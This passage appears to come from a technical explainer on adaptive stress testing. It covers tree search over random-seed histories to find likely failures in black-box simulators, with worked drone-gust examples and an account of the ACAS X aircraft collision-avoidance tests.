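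Seeds make the duplication worse. With $2^{32}$ possible seeds, about 429 million produce a gust, so the three-gust fall alone has about $8 \times 10^{25}$ seed histories. In the semiconductor tests of Elhagrasy and colleagues, each of the $2^{32}$ seeds selects one of 288 combinations of voltage, current, temperature and duration. Around 15 million seeds therefore apply the same stress to the device, and the tree has a separate branch for each one the search tries.

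Programs that play board games face the same problem but can address it because they can read the board. Two orders of moves often lead to the same position, which players call a transposition. *Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2021), a review of the field, notes that programs often keep one node per sequence of moves anyway. This duplicates positions but makes it simple to discard the unused part of the tree after each real move. *Monte-Carlo Graph Search for AlphaZero* (2020) describes the alternative for AlphaZero, a program that combines tree search with a neural network. The search computes a short key from each position and looks it up in a table. If another sequence has already reached that position, the search connects the two branches and reuses the existing estimate.

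Even with full access to the state, merging needs some care, because the value of a state in a run of fixed length depends on how many steps remain. A drone with its counter at one has a 0.01 chance of falling if three steps remain, and no chance if only one remains. *Graph-Based Stochastic Power-UCT* (2026) therefore treats the pair of state and depth as the standard label for such problems. It treats merging on the state alone as an option that shares more information but combines cases with different numbers of steps remaining. In a 50-step gust example, the standard label would need 198 nodes.

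A tester without access to the state has no equivalent of the lookup key. The values that Step returns can't replace it, because different disturbances can have the same likelihood and different states can have the same miss distance. Experiments can show that two histories lead to different states, if the same continuation causes a failure after one but not the other. They can't establish that the states are the same, because an untried continuation might reveal a difference. For example, a counter of zero and a counter of one produce the same outcome for every continuation except those that begin with two gusts followed by a calm step or the end of the run.

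The size of the loss depends on the simulator. In the gust example it is very large, because the state is tiny. In the aircraft simulator, the disturbances are continuous, and Lee and colleagues treat every sample as unique. Two different histories would then almost never lead to exactly the same state, so a search that merged equal states would rarely find any to merge. The loss there is that a search that uses only histories can't detect when two states are similar, as when two encounters differ only by a few feet of altitude. A method that reads the state can apply what it has learned from one encounter to the other, if it has a sensible measure of similarity.

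### Stateless model checking

Software engineers used a similar idea before anyone applied it to aircraft. In a concurrent program, a scheduler chooses the order in which several threads run, and some errors appear only in particular orders. *Stateless model checking* looks for these errors by running the real program repeatedly, each time with a different schedule. The schedule serves as the action history because, with the program's input fixed, it determines what the program does.

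Stateless model checking has a similar motive and the same drawback. *A New Approach to Stateless Model Checking of LTL Properties* (2016) explains that capturing and controlling the whole state of a large program can be difficult or impossible, so the checker captures none of it and re-executes the program instead. As a result, the search cannot recognise a state it has visited before. *Stateful Dynamic Partial Order Reduction for Model Checking Event-Driven Applications* (2021) therefore gives every state the stateless search reaches its own identifier, even if some of those states are equal, in a proof that compares this search with one that stores states.

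*Stateless Model Checking under a Reads-Value-From Equivalence* (2021) describes how model checkers group schedules that must produce the same behaviour and try to run only a few from each group. For example, swapping two neighbouring operations changes nothing if they belong to different threads and use different variables. Stress testers mostly can't group schedules this way because it depends on knowing what the operations do. A tester who knew that every calm step resets the drone's counter could similarly merge all histories of equal length that end in calm, but a tester with a closed binary has no such rule to apply.

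### Histories in partially observable problems

The theory of partially observable Markov decision processes also uses a history in place of a hidden state, but in the form that Sitorus and colleagues give, the history lists every action so far together with the observation that followed it. The observations are needed because the outcome of each action is partly random. Even with them, the history usually yields only a belief state rather than the state itself.

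If the tester lets the wind blow at random and sees only that the drone is still in the air after two steps, the counter is at zero with probability 0.9, at one with probability 0.09 and at two with probability 0.01. If the tester instead chose seeds 41 and 42 for these two steps, the counter is certain to be at one, and observations add no information about it. When the tester controls all the randomness, the actions determine the observations, so the action history alone is enough to label the state.

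A history can fix the state without the tester knowing what that state is. The seed history fixes the counter at one, but the tester can't read that value off the list. A planner can track a belief state instead. Elhagrasy and colleagues point out that a belief state contains everything in the history that matters for the next decision, so the planner can discard the history. Two histories that produce the same belief then become one case. But computing the belief requires a model of how the hidden state changes and how it produces the observations, which a black-box tester doesn't have. An action history requires no model, but it grows with every step, and two different histories never merge into one case.

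### PEGASUS and random numbers fixed in advance

Ng and Jordan (2000) had already shown in *PEGASUS* that controlling a simulator's random numbers can turn a random problem into a deterministic one. They were looking for good policies, such as a rule for riding a simulated bicycle, rather than failures. Policies are hard to compare in a random simulator because one may do better than another only through luck.

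Ng and Jordan's method starts from a simulator that takes its random numbers from the user instead of generating them. They describe it as a function $g(s, a, p)$ that returns the next state, where $s$ is the current state, $a$ is the policy's action and $p$ is a number between 0 and 1. The action here belongs to the policy, and nothing the tester chooses corresponds to it. If $p$ is uniformly random, $g$ produces next states with the correct probabilities. Ng and Jordan observe that most simulators already contain such a function and only need to let the user supply the random numbers. A physical apparatus doesn't provide such a function, even if someone can reset it.

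They then move all the randomness to the start of the run. The new state is the old state together with an endless list of random numbers, and each step uses up one of them:

$$(s, p_1, p_2, \dots) \;\to\; (g(s, a, p_1), p_2, p_3, \dots).$$

Nothing random happens after the start. The method draws a few of these lists, called scenarios, runs every policy on the same ones and picks the policy with the best average result. With 30 scenarios, it found policies that rode the bicycle to a goal one kilometre away along almost straight paths. The median distance ridden was at most 1.07 kilometres for all ten policies it produced, whereas earlier work on the same simulator reported rides of about 7 kilometres. Course notes from the University of Washington reduce the idea to the practical trick of fixing the random seed in a simulator that is otherwise deterministic.

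PEGASUS and adaptive stress testing both assume that supplying the random numbers gives control over everything that would otherwise be left to chance. PEGASUS holds the random numbers fixed and searches over policies, while adaptive stress testing holds the policy fixed, because it is the system under test, and searches over the random numbers. PEGASUS can also read the state and pass it to the policy, so it doesn't need to use the random numbers as a label for the state.

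Ng and Jordan also tested what happens when the link between a random number and its effect is scrambled. In a small grid world, an agent had to walk to a corner while a fifth of its moves went in a random direction. The program could compare all 65,536 possible policies directly. A second version passed each random number through a hash function, which shuffles numbers irregularly, with a different shuffle for each pair of state and action. The probabilities stayed the same, but the chosen policies did somewhat worse. A more complicated link makes some policies more likely to look good on the chosen scenarios by luck. Ng and Jordan prove that in an extreme case, with infinitely many actions, no finite number of scenarios prevents this.

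Scrambling harms a search over seeds for a different reason. PEGASUS never searches for better random numbers, so a shuffle that treated all states and actions alike would not harm it. A stress test does search for them, and because a pseudorandom generator turns each seed into a disturbance, neighbouring seeds produce disturbances with no resemblance that could guide the search.

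## How does a tree search run on action histories?

*Monte Carlo tree search* (MCTS) is a way of choosing which beginnings of a run to keep and extend. In 2018, Lee and colleagues adapted it to simulators that accept only seeds and named the result MCTS-SA, where SA stands for "seed-action".

The search builds a tree in which every node is an action history. The root is the empty history, and each branch is a seed that the search has tried after the history above it. For a history $h$ and a seed $a$, the search stores $N(h)$, the number of visits to the node; $N(h,a)$, the number of times it chose the seed there; and $Q(h,a)$, the average *return* of the runs that used the seed at that point. A return is the sum of the rewards from that step to the end of the run.

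### One run of the search

Each run goes from a reset to a terminal state:

1. *Reset.* The program calls Initialize and starts with the empty history.
2. *Selection.* At each node it reaches, the program adds one to $N(h)$ and counts the seeds it has already tried there, $|X(h)|$. If $|X(h)| < kN(h)^\alpha$, it draws a new seed at random. Otherwise it takes the tried seed with the highest value of $$Q(h,a) + c\sqrt{\frac{\ln N(h)}{N(h,a)}}.$$ It calls Step with the chosen seed and adds the seed to the history.
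3. *Expansion.* When the history is no longer in the tree, the program adds it as a new node.
4. *Rollout.* From the new node, the program draws every seed uniformly at random until the run ends.
5. *Backup.* For each seed on the branch, the program adds one to $N(h,a)$ and moves the average towards the new return $q$, by adding $(q - Q(h,a))/N(h,a)$ to $Q(h,a)$.
6. *Record.* If the whole run has a higher return than any earlier run, the program saves its complete list of seeds.

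After a set number of runs, the program returns the saved list, which anyone with the simulator can replay.

The formula in step 2 comes from *Bandit Based Monte-Carlo Planning* (Kocsis and Szepesvári, 2006), which named the resulting algorithm UCT. The formula's first term favours seeds that have done well. The second term is a bonus for seeds with few trials. It shrinks each time the search uses the seed and grows slowly while the search uses others. The constant $c$ sets the weight of the bonus.

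The limit $kN(h)^\alpha$ is called *progressive widening*. Without it, the search would never use a seed twice, because an untried seed has $N(h,a) = 0$ and therefore an infinite bonus, and with billions of possible seeds there is always another untried one. Lee and colleagues use $k = 0.5$ and $\alpha = 0.85$, which allows 4 seeds at a node after 10 visits, 26 after 100 and 178 after 1,000. On its other visits, the search reuses seeds it has already tried, so their averages are based on more than one run.

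Because uniformly drawn seeds reproduce the disturbance model, a rollout is just an ordinary simulation that starts from the end of the branch.

### What the search rewards

Reinforcement learning maximises a sum of rewards, while the path likelihood is a product. The reward for an ordinary step is therefore the logarithm of the disturbance's likelihood, since the logarithms add up to the logarithm of the product:

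$$R = \begin{cases} R_E & \text{if the run has ended in a failure} \\ -d & \text{if the run has ended without a failure} \\ \ln p(x \mid s) & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

Here $R_E$ is a fixed nonnegative bonus, and $d$ is the *miss distance*, a nonnegative number that measures how close a safe run came to a failure. The tester defines $d$ for each application. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues use the straight-line distance between them at their closest point. All failures get the same bonus, however bad they are, so once the search has found one, it can improve its return only by finding a more likely failure.

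The 2015 version by Lee and colleagues first used a simpler reward: zero for a failure, minus infinity for a safe run, and the log-likelihood otherwise. All safe runs then score the same, so the search is largely random sampling until it finds a failure. A single safe run through a branch also lowers the branch's average to minus infinity, and no later failure can raise it. Lee and colleagues replaced the infinite penalty with one based on the miss distance before running their aircraft experiments.

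### When does a failure outrank a safe run?

In the 2018 paper, Lee and colleagues argue that maximising this return also solves the original problem of finding the most likely failure. Their derivation first writes the return as

$$\sum_t \ln p(x_t \mid s_t) + R_E \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{failure}\} - d \cdot \mathbb{1}\{\text{no failure}\}.$$

The last line replaces the sum of logarithms with the product $\prod_t p(x_t \mid s_t)$ and leaves the other two terms unchanged. The paper justifies this by the convexity of the logarithm, but the logarithm is concave, and the argument needs it to be increasing. Because it is increasing, the run with the largest sum of logarithms also has the largest product, but this guarantees the same best run only if nothing else is added to either. Here a bonus and a miss distance are added, so the replacement can change which run scores highest, since a log-likelihood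 of −7 changes the total far more than a likelihood of 0.001.

The two lines rank the runs in the gust example differently. Suppose the bonus is zero and every safe run has a miss distance of 1. With the sum of logarithms, five calm steps score $5\ln 0.9 - 1 = -1.53$ and three gusts score $\ln 0.001 = -6.91$, so the safe run scores higher. With the product, five calm steps score $0.59 - 1 = -0.41$ and three gusts score 0.001, so the failure scores higher.

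The conclusion still holds under a condition that Lee and colleagues state in words, namely that the difference between $R_E$ and $-d$ must be large enough. Let $L_{\text{fail}}$ be the path likelihood of the most likely failure, and $L_{\text{safe}}$ and $d_{\text{safe}}$ the path likelihood and miss distance of a safe run. The failure has the highest return if, for every safe run,

$$R_E + d_{\text{safe}} > \ln L_{\text{safe}} - \ln L_{\text{fail}}.$$

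In the gust example, the likeliest safe run is five calm steps, and the gap on the right is $-0.53 + 6.91 = 6.38$. Three gusts is therefore the best run if the bonus plus the miss distance exceeds 6.38 for every safe run. If that sum exceeds 8.79 for every safe run, then every fall, even the one with likelihood 0.00009, outranks every safe run.

Whether the condition holds can depend on the unit of the miss distance. Lee and colleagues count a failure when two aircraft come within 100 feet vertically and 500 feet horizontally at the same time, so a safe run always has a miss distance of at least 100 feet. In feet, this distance is enough to offset a log-likelihood gap of almost 100, so a safe run could be $10^{43}$ times as likely as a failure and still score lower. In nautical miles, the same distance is 0.016 and offsets almost no gap, so a tester who used that unit would need a large bonus.

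### Guiding the search towards a failure

Once the search has found a failure, a large bonus ranks it above every safe run. To help the search find one, the reward must also rank safe runs by how close they came to failure. The table shows two returns for each of four runs of the gust example, both with a bonus of 10. One return uses a fixed penalty of 30 for every safe run. The other uses a miss distance, which is 10 times the number of gusts by which the longest unbroken series fell short of three. The simulator computes the miss distance internally, so the tester still doesn't see the counter.

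| Run | Log-likelihood | Return with fixed penalty | Return with miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| five calm steps | −0.53 | −30.53 | −30.53 |
| gust, then four calm steps | −2.72 | −32.72 | −22.72 |
| gust, gust, then three calm steps | −4.92 | −34.92 | −14.92 |
| gust, gust, gust | −6.91 | 3.09 | 3.09 |

With the fixed penalty, a run's return gets worse as the run gets closer to a fall and jumps up only at the last gust. Gusts lower the reward because they are unlikely, so until the search finds a fall, it favours calm weather, which is worse than having no guidance.

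A miss distance removes the problem only if it is weighted heavily enough. Replacing a calm step with a gust divides the path likelihood by nine, which lowers the log-likelihood by $\ln 9 = 2.20$. If each missing gust counted for 1 instead of 10, adding a gust would reduce the miss-distance penalty by only 1, so calm steps would still score higher, even though a bonus of 10 would be enough to rank falls above safe runs. The tester therefore has to check the scale both for the comparison between failures and safe runs and for the steps that lead up to a failure. Even a well-scaled miss distance can guide the search in the wrong direction if getting closer to a failure by that measure doesn't make one more likely.

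The first six runs, which use the published widening settings and $c = 10$, show how the two rewards guide the search. Seed 41 again gives calm and seed 42 gives a gust, and every later step happens to be calm.

| Run | Limit at the root | First seed | Return with fixed penalty | Return with miss distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | none yet | random, not stored | −30.53 | −30.53 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 41, new | −30.53 | −30.53 |
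| 3 | 0.90 | 41, again | −30.53 | −30.53 |
| 4 | 1.27 | 42, new | −32.72 | −22.72 |
| 5 | 1.62 | 42, by the formula | −32.72 | −22.72 |
| 6 | 1.96 | 41 with fixed penalty, 42 with miss distance | −30.53 | −22.72 |

Run 1 only creates the root and does a rollout from it. In run 2 the root has no seeds, so the search draws one, seed 41. In run 3 the root already has one seed and the limit is below one, so the search reuses seed 41. In run 4 the limit passes one, so the search adds seed 42.

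In run 5, the formula determines the choice of seed for the first time. Seed 42 has had one trial and seed 41 two, so their bonuses are 11.77 and 8.33. With the miss distance, the search chooses seed 42, which scores −10.95 against −22.20 for seed 41. With the fixed penalty, seed 42 scores −20.95 against −22.20, and the search chooses it only because of its larger bonus.

By run 6, both seeds have had two trials and their bonuses are equal, so each search picks the seed with the better average. The search that uses the miss distance stays with the gust, while the one that uses the fixed penalty returns to calm. If the rest of the run is random, a fall is nearly six times as likely after a gust (probability 0.0109) as after a calm start (0.0019). The search with the fixed penalty is therefore avoiding the branch where it is more likely to find a fall.

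### Why the best run needs a separate record

The values in the tree are averages, but the tester wants a single run. Suppose the search that uses the miss distance has reached the history "gust, gust". One random continuation in ten ends in a fall and returns 3.09. The other nine are safe and return about −15.4 on average, so the average for the branch is about −13.5. The branch correctly ranks above most others, but the tester can't tell from this average that one of its runs ended in a fall.

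The program keeps a separate record of the best run because the tree may not contain the failure. Each run adds one node to the tree, and the tree does not keep the seeds of the rollout that follows. Lee and colleagues point out that the best run will probably come from a rollout, so the program would lose it without the record. The record also ensures that the best result never gets worse, even if a bad decision in the tree wastes runs.

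AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.algos.mcts module* describes a queue that keeps several of the highest-scoring runs instead of one. The extra runs are useful if the best one is uninteresting, although they may be variations of the same failure.

### Replay in the 2015 and 2018 versions

The two versions differ in how they return to a node. The 2015 version chooses one seed at a time, as a game-playing program chooses its moves. It builds a tree from the current history and commits to the possible next seed with the highest average. It then builds a tree from the longer history and repeats the process until the run ends. Before every trial, a function called GoToState resets the simulator and replays all the seeds committed so far.

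The 2018 version never commits to an action and starts every run at the root. The program calls Step for each seed it selects, so moving down the tree repeats the earlier steps and puts the simulator in the state that matches the node the search reaches. The program therefore needs no separate replay function.

This works only if the program calls Step at each level as it descends the tree. The 2015 procedure, as printed, omits this call when it follows a seed it has already tried. It looks up the stored reward and moves to the next node without advancing the simulator. That would be harmless if the program passed the state from one function to the next, but a simulator that holds its state internally stays where it was. In the gust example, the search could follow two stored gusts, try a third, and record the outcome of a single gust under the label "42, 42, 42". The slip seems to be confined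 to the printed version. AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.mcts.MCTSdpw*, which also replays before each trial and commits to one action at a time, calls the simulator at every level of the tree.

According to AST Toolbox's *Source code for ast_toolbox.algos.mcts*, the program replays each of its stored best runs after the search and stops with an error if the reward is different. A replay needs the run's full list of actions. In AST Toolbox's *ast_toolbox.mcts.AdaptiveStressTesting module*, each node holds only a time index, the last action and a link to its parent, so a function recovers the list by following the links back to the root.

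A search that commits to an action can't take back a bad choice. In the gust example with the fixed penalty, random continuations return about −31.3 on average after a calm first step and −33.2 after a gust. A search that commits based on those averages chooses calm and can then no longer reach the most likely failure, which is three gusts at the start. The most likely failure it can still reach has a likelihood of 0.0009 instead of 0.001. The loss is small here only because the drone can fall in almost the same way one step later.

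### The cost of replay

In the 2018 version, every run costs one reset and one call to Step for each of its steps. Lee and colleagues therefore put the running time of a search with $n$ runs in proportion to

$$n\,(t_{\text{reset}} + m\,t_{\text{step}}),$$

if a run has $m$ steps on average, a reset takes $t_{\text{reset}}$ and a single step takes $t_{\text{step}}$. Their search on two-aircraft encounters used 2,000 runs of at most 50 steps, which makes about 100,000 calls to Step.

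The 2015 version lists the same two settings, but the number of runs there seems to be per decision, since the paper shows a tree of 1,000 runs for a single decision. Fifty decisions with 2,000 runs each, and 50 steps per run including the replay, would take 5 million calls. The AST Toolbox documentation estimates the number of calls as the number of iterations times the square of the path length, which gives the same total.

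A *snapshot*, a saved copy of the full simulator state that the program can load directly, would make replay unnecessary. In the 2015 version, the replay before each trial grows from 0 steps at the first decision to 49 at the last, an average of 24.5 out of 50, so snapshots would save nearly half the calls to Step. In the 2018 version, a snapshot at each node would save only the steps inside the tree. With the published settings, that is one or two steps per run, or about 3 per cent, if the search spreads its visits evenly, and saving and loading the state would offset some of the saving. A tester using the 2018 version therefore loses little by having no access to the state, unless a reset is slow.

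### How deep the tree gets

Snapshots would save so little because the tree is very shallow. The calculation below uses the published settings, not measurements from the experiments.

After 2,000 runs, the root has 1,999 visits, because the first run only created it. Progressive widening allows it $0.5 \times 1999^{0.85} \approx 320$ seeds, so each seed gets about six visits if the search spreads them evenly. The first visit creates the seed's node, and the other five allow two more seeds below it, with two or three visits each. One more level uses almost all the remaining visits, and the deepest node is four steps from the root.

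In a 50-step run, the tree therefore covers the first two or three steps on average, and the last of these usually comes from a newly drawn seed. The remaining steps are random. About 320 of the 2,000 runs are entirely random because each is the first to use its seed at the root.

The formula gives good branches more visits, but even a strong bias towards them adds only a few levels compared with spreading visits evenly. If one seed at every node received half of that node's visits, the visit counts along the best branch would be 2,000, 1,000, 500 and so on, reaching one after 11 steps and leaving the other 39 steps random.

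A search whose tree covers only the early steps of a run can still work if early disturbances have lasting effects. A turn in the first seconds of an encounter can decide whether two aircraft will be close to each other half a minute later. In the aircraft experiments, the search found near-collisions where random sampling with the same computing time found none. The search would do much worse on a failure that needs a particular series of disturbances near step 40 and gives no sign of danger before then. The gust example does not show this weakness because a tree four steps deep covers most of a five-step run.

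The 2015 version searches deeper but needs more runs. Each time it commits to a seed, the root of the search moves one step forward, so it chooses each of the 50 seeds from trials at that seed's own step. This takes 50 times as many calls to Step. A tester can also increase the depth by lowering $k$ or $\alpha$, which allows fewer seeds at each node and gives each one more visits. With $\alpha = 0.5$, for example, the root would have about 23 seeds with 87 visits each. But only one seed in ten produces a gust, so 23 seeds would include two or three gusts on average, and one search in eleven would have none at the root.

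The choice of $c$ also affects the depth, and it must suit the scale of the returns. In the 2015 paper, the average returns plotted for the aircraft searches are roughly −1,400 to −2,200. Log-densities of around −40 are too small to account for this, so most of the return must be miss distance, presumably in feet. Lee and colleagues use $c = 100$. At the end of the search, a root seed with six visits then has a bonus of about 113, and two seeds whose average miss distances differ by less than 100 feet get broadly similar numbers of visits.

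This scale is sensible for finding a failure but coarse for the second aim, finding a likely one. The published aircraft failures have densities from about $10^{-4}$ down to $10^{-19}$, a difference of roughly 35 in the natural logarithm. If one root seed had an average return 35 higher than another, the formula would give it about 13 visits and the other six, so a difference of fifteen orders of magnitude in density would only double the visits. With these settings, much of the improvement in likelihood has to come from lucky rollouts that the search records as its best run.

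### What the convergence proofs cover

Lee and colleagues note that tree search with progressive widening converges to the optimal solution as the number of runs grows. Kocsis and Szepesvári showed that UCT's choices become optimal in the limit for problems with a finite horizon or discounted rewards. *POLY-HOOT*, a paper on planning with continuous actions, points out that their proof depends on a statistical assumption that is unlikely to hold in general, and that a later analysis avoids this assumption by replacing the logarithmic bonus with a polynomial one. Auger, Couëtoux and Teytaud (2013), in *Continuous Upper Confidence Trees with Polynomial Exploration*, add that the proof covered only finite sets of actions, and they extend it to continuous ones for fully observable decision processes.

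A search over action histories can satisfy the requirement of full observability because it uses the history as its state, and the history is always known. The number of seeds is also finite, but far larger than any search could try. A proof about the limit of infinitely many runs therefore gives very little assurance about a search that stops after 2,000.

The best run on record would eventually be the right one for a simpler reason too. As the number of runs grows, progressive widening keeps adding new seeds at the root, and the first run with each new seed is an ordinary random simulation. With unlimited runs, these simulations will eventually include the most likely failure, which becomes the best run on record if the reward ranks it first. Random sampling offers the same guarantee without a tree, so the case for tree search depends on how soon it finds failures in practice.

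Domshlak and Feldman, in *To UCT, or not to UCT?*, argue that UCT is unlikely to be the best tree search for *online* decisions, where a program plans from its current state and then acts. Their objection applies most directly to the 2015 version, which works this way. The 2018 version returns a complete run without having to commit to a first step. Either version could use a different selection formula and keep everything else, since the use of histories as states doesn't depend on how the search chooses among them.

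### Comparing path densities

When disturbances are continuous, the search ranks failures by a product of probability densities, and each density depends on the unit of measurement. Suppose a position sensor has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres. An error of zero has a density of about 4 per metre, or 0.04 per centimetre. One more step with no error therefore multiplies the path density by about 4 if errors are measured in metres, but divides it by about 25 if they are measured in centimetres.

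The choice of unit doesn't affect how two runs rank if they have the same length and the same kinds of disturbance, because it changes both products by the same factor. If the runs differ in length, it can reverse their order. With metres, a search would score higher by adding uneventful steps before a failure, whereas with centimetres it would score higher by reaching the failure early. Probabilities don't have this problem, since they have no unit and cannot exceed one.

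Two published aircraft encounters show how a change of units can reverse a ranking by density. One ends in a near-collision after 36 seconds and has a density of $5.3 \times 10^{-18}$. The other ends after 48 seconds and has a density of $6.5 \times 10^{-17}$, which makes it look about 12 times as likely. The simulation advances in one-second steps, so the second run has 12 more steps. If each step contributed the density of one acceleration in knots per second, changing to kilometres per hour per second would reduce the longer run's density by a further factor of $1.852^{12}$, or about 1,600, relative to the shorter run's. The shorter run would then look about 130 times as likely as the longer one.

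Lee and colleagues describe the density cautiously, as a "likelihood metric" for relative comparison in their 2015 paper and as an unnormalised measure in their 2018 paper. Even a relative comparison is safe only between runs of similar length that draw the same variables. A tester comparing runs of different lengths could divide each step's density by the highest density possible at that step. This removes the unit and keeps every factor at or below one, but the result measures how ordinary each disturbance was rather than how likely the run was.

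## What has the method found in systems with hidden state?

The tests of ACAS X are the most direct trial of a search over seeds, because ACAS X had a memory that the testers could neither read nor set. Lee and colleagues ran the tests while the system was still in development, as part of the team that validated it for the Federal Aviation Administration. Some experiments compare ACAS X with its predecessor, the Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS), which entered service in 1993.

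### How the tests of ACAS X worked

The binary had two functions, one to initialise it and one to step it forward. At each step, the simulator passed in the aircraft's own vertical speed, altitude, heading and height above ground, along with the distance, bearing and altitude of every other aircraft. The main output was a *resolution advisory*, an instruction to the pilot to fly at a certain vertical speed. These advisories typically come 20 to 40 seconds before a possible collision. A first advisory might be to climb at 1,500 feet per minute, and a later one can increase the rate to 2,500 or reverse the direction. ACAS X also sends coordination messages to nearby aircraft, so that two aircraft on a collision course don't both climb.

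The starting situations came from two encounter models. For two aircraft, Lee and colleagues used a statistical model fitted to radar data from the whole US airspace. Its two parts describe how the aircraft are placed at their closest approach and how pilots' commands change over time. For three aircraft, they used the *Star model*, which spaces the aircraft evenly around a circle and points them all at the centre, where they would meet after about 40 seconds if nobody intervened.

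The search controlled only what the pilots would do on their own. The simulated pilots took five seconds to respond to a first advisory and three to respond to later ones. Until they responded, they kept flying as they intended or kept following the previous advisory. After that, they complied perfectly in the vertical direction, while their speed and turns still followed the random model. The sensors had no noise, and everything else in the simulation was deterministic. The hidden state included ACAS X's tracking estimates, the pilots' pending advisories, and the coordination messages between the aircraft.

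A failure was a *near mid-air collision*, in which two aircraft come closer than 500 feet horizontally and 100 feet vertically at the same time.

| | Two aircraft | Three aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| Starting situations | 100, from the radar-based model | 100, from the Star model |
| Runs per search | 2,000 | 1,000 |
| Longest run | 50 one-second steps | 50 one-second steps |
| Searches that found a near mid-air collision | 18 | 25 |

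Each of these counts is the number of starting situations from which a search found at least one failure, however unlikely, so the counts aren't failure rates. The 82 two-aircraft searches that found no failures don't prove that their starting situations were safe. The higher count for three aircraft doesn't measure how much danger a third aircraft adds, because the Star model aims every aircraft at the same point.

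The 2015 and 2018 papers report the same counts, the same prototype and the same example encounters, so they seem to describe a single set of experiments. It is unclear whether the 2015 or the 2018 version of the search produced the results, so the amount of computation used is uncertain by a factor of about 50.

### A crossing during the pilot's delay

In one two-aircraft encounter, ACAS X advised the first aircraft to climb and the second to descend. The first pilot took five seconds to respond, and the two aircraft crossed in altitude during that delay. The first aircraft then began its climb from below the second, so obeying the advisory brought them closer together. ACAS X reversed its advice, but the pilots needed another three seconds to respond, and the aircraft came too close 36 seconds into the encounter.

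The timing of the crossing was the main problem, but the aircraft were also turning towards each other, and the first aircraft had made two vertical manoeuvres before the advisory. Lee and colleagues found that few failures had a single cause.

Just after the crossing, the lower aircraft was about to climb because of an advisory waiting in the simulated pilot's queue. An observer could not have predicted the climb from positions and speeds alone. The search distinguished this situation from harmless ones using only the sequence of seeds that had led to it.

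Other failures resulted from more extreme manoeuvres. In some, a pilot manoeuvred hard against an advisory during the five-second delay and then complied, although ACAS X resolved most encounters of this type. In others, two aircraft were about to pass each other in level flight when one suddenly accelerated vertically towards the other.

### The three-aircraft deadlock

The three-aircraft searches found a fault in how the aircraft coordinate. Each pair of aircraft exchanges messages that in effect determine which one climbs and which descends. In an ordinary three-aircraft encounter, one aircraft receives conflicting messages from the other two and stays level while they climb or descend around it.

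In the failures, all three aircraft received conflicting messages. This can happen if aircraft A is to pass above B, B above C and C above A. Each pair has a consistent plan, but the three plans cannot all be followed at once. ACAS X then gave every aircraft the same vertical speed. The aircraft followed it, so they gained no vertical separation and kept closing horizontally until a near mid-air collision at 38 seconds.

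Lee and colleagues learned from the developers that this was a known problem, which the TCAS and ACAS X teams were both working on. The search had still found it without access to the coordination logic, in a system whose relevant memory was spread across three copies of a closed binary. This is good evidence that the method can find failures of this kind, though it doesn't show how many other faults the search would miss.

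### Comparison with random sampling

Lee and colleagues compared tree search with random sampling on 100 two-aircraft encounters, giving both methods the same computing time on a laptop. They limited time rather than the number of runs because tree search does extra work between runs. With budgets of up to about 2,500 seconds, tree search found more failures as the budget grew, while random sampling found none. Tree search also found runs with higher returns.

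Random sampling found no failures partly because of how the experiment was set up. In a separate evaluation of a later ACAS X version on almost 6 million encounters, about 1.7 in every 10,000 ended in a near mid-air collision. At that rate, 100 searches of 2,000 random runs each would produce about 35. Official safety evaluations include sensor noise and altimeter errors and cover millions of different encounters. The comparison between tree search and random sampling used perfect sensors and only 100 starting situations, which may have made failures much rarer. The tree search clearly did better in this experiment, but its advantage could be smaller in a simulation with more sources of failure.

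The tree search was also compared only with random sampling, which doesn't use the miss distance while it runs. The experiment therefore can't show how much of the benefit came from the tree and how much came from having any guidance. A simpler method could replay the beginning of the best run so far and draw new seeds for the rest, with no more access to the simulator than the tree search had. If that method found as many failures, there would be little reason to build a tree.

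Lee and colleagues also couldn't run a search that reads the state, because the binary was closed. The experiment therefore shows that a search can succeed without the state, but not how much access to the state would have helped.

### Would these failures happen in real flight?

Lee and colleagues judged many of the failures to be very rare in real operations. In one, an aircraft turned at about one and a half times the standard rate while the other descended quickly. Pilots seldom fly like this. The real system also issues *traffic alerts*, which warn pilots about nearby aircraft well before the first advisory and make a sudden manoeuvre towards another aircraft less likely. The simulation left out this effect, so the search overestimated the probability of such manoeuvres.

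The path likelihood also omits the probability of the starting situation, because each search begins from a fixed arrangement of aircraft and only the disturbances after that are counted. A failure can therefore have a high path likelihood even though its starting situation almost never occurs. Lee and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft in one failure began in positions that they might never reach in practice.

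The assumptions also exclude some failures that may be common. The search can't find a collision that begins with a bad distance measurement, because the simulated sensors have no noise. The simulated pilots always comply after a fixed delay, so it also can't find a collision in which a pilot ignores an advisory or takes ten seconds to respond. These limits come from the simulated environment rather than the search over seeds.

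Finding even an improbable failure can be useful to a designer. ACAS X could issue advisories earlier to guard against sudden manoeuvres, but it would then issue more unnecessary ones. The developers therefore have to weigh how likely each failure is against the drawbacks of preventing it. Lee and colleagues reported their findings to the development team and say the findings contributed to the certification case. RTCA, a US body that develops aviation standards, accepted ACAS X as the successor to TCAS in September 2018.

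### Searching for failures that only one system has

Developers who replace an old system with a new one may want to find situations that the old system handles and the new one doesn't. *Differential adaptive stress testing* runs two simulators side by side, identical except for the system under test, and gives both the same seed at every step. The search looks for a sequence of seeds that makes the new system fail while the old one stays safe. The pair can be treated as one seed-action simulator, so the tree search needs no changes.

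Let $e_1$ and $e_2$ be one if the respective system fails and zero otherwise, and let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the miss distances. The return is

$$R_E(e_1 - e_2) - d_1(1 - e_1) + d_2(1 - e_2) + \sum_t \left(\ln p_{1,t} + \ln p_{2,t}\right),$$

where $p_{1,t}$ and $p_{2,t}$ are the likelihoods of the disturbances in the two simulators. The search gains from bringing the first pair of aircraft together and from keeping the second pair apart.

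In the gust example, suppose a second controller cuts the motors after four gusts in a row instead of three. With the sequence gust, gust, gust, calm, calm, only the first drone falls. In a five-step run, the probability that the first falls and the second survives is 0.0026. A search for cases where the second falls and the first survives would find nothing, because any wind that brings down the second drone also brings down the first.

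Unlike the single-system return, this return can rank a run in which both systems stay safe above one in which the first system fails. Suppose both stay safe, with miss distances of 600 feet for the first and 2,000 feet for the second. Leaving the likelihoods aside, this run scores 1,400. If the first system fails and the second has a miss distance of 700 feet, the score is $R_E + 700$, where $R_E$ is the bonus for a failure. The failure ranks higher only if $R_E$ is more than 700, so the tester needs a bonus large enough that a very wide miss in the second simulator can't outrank a failure in the first.

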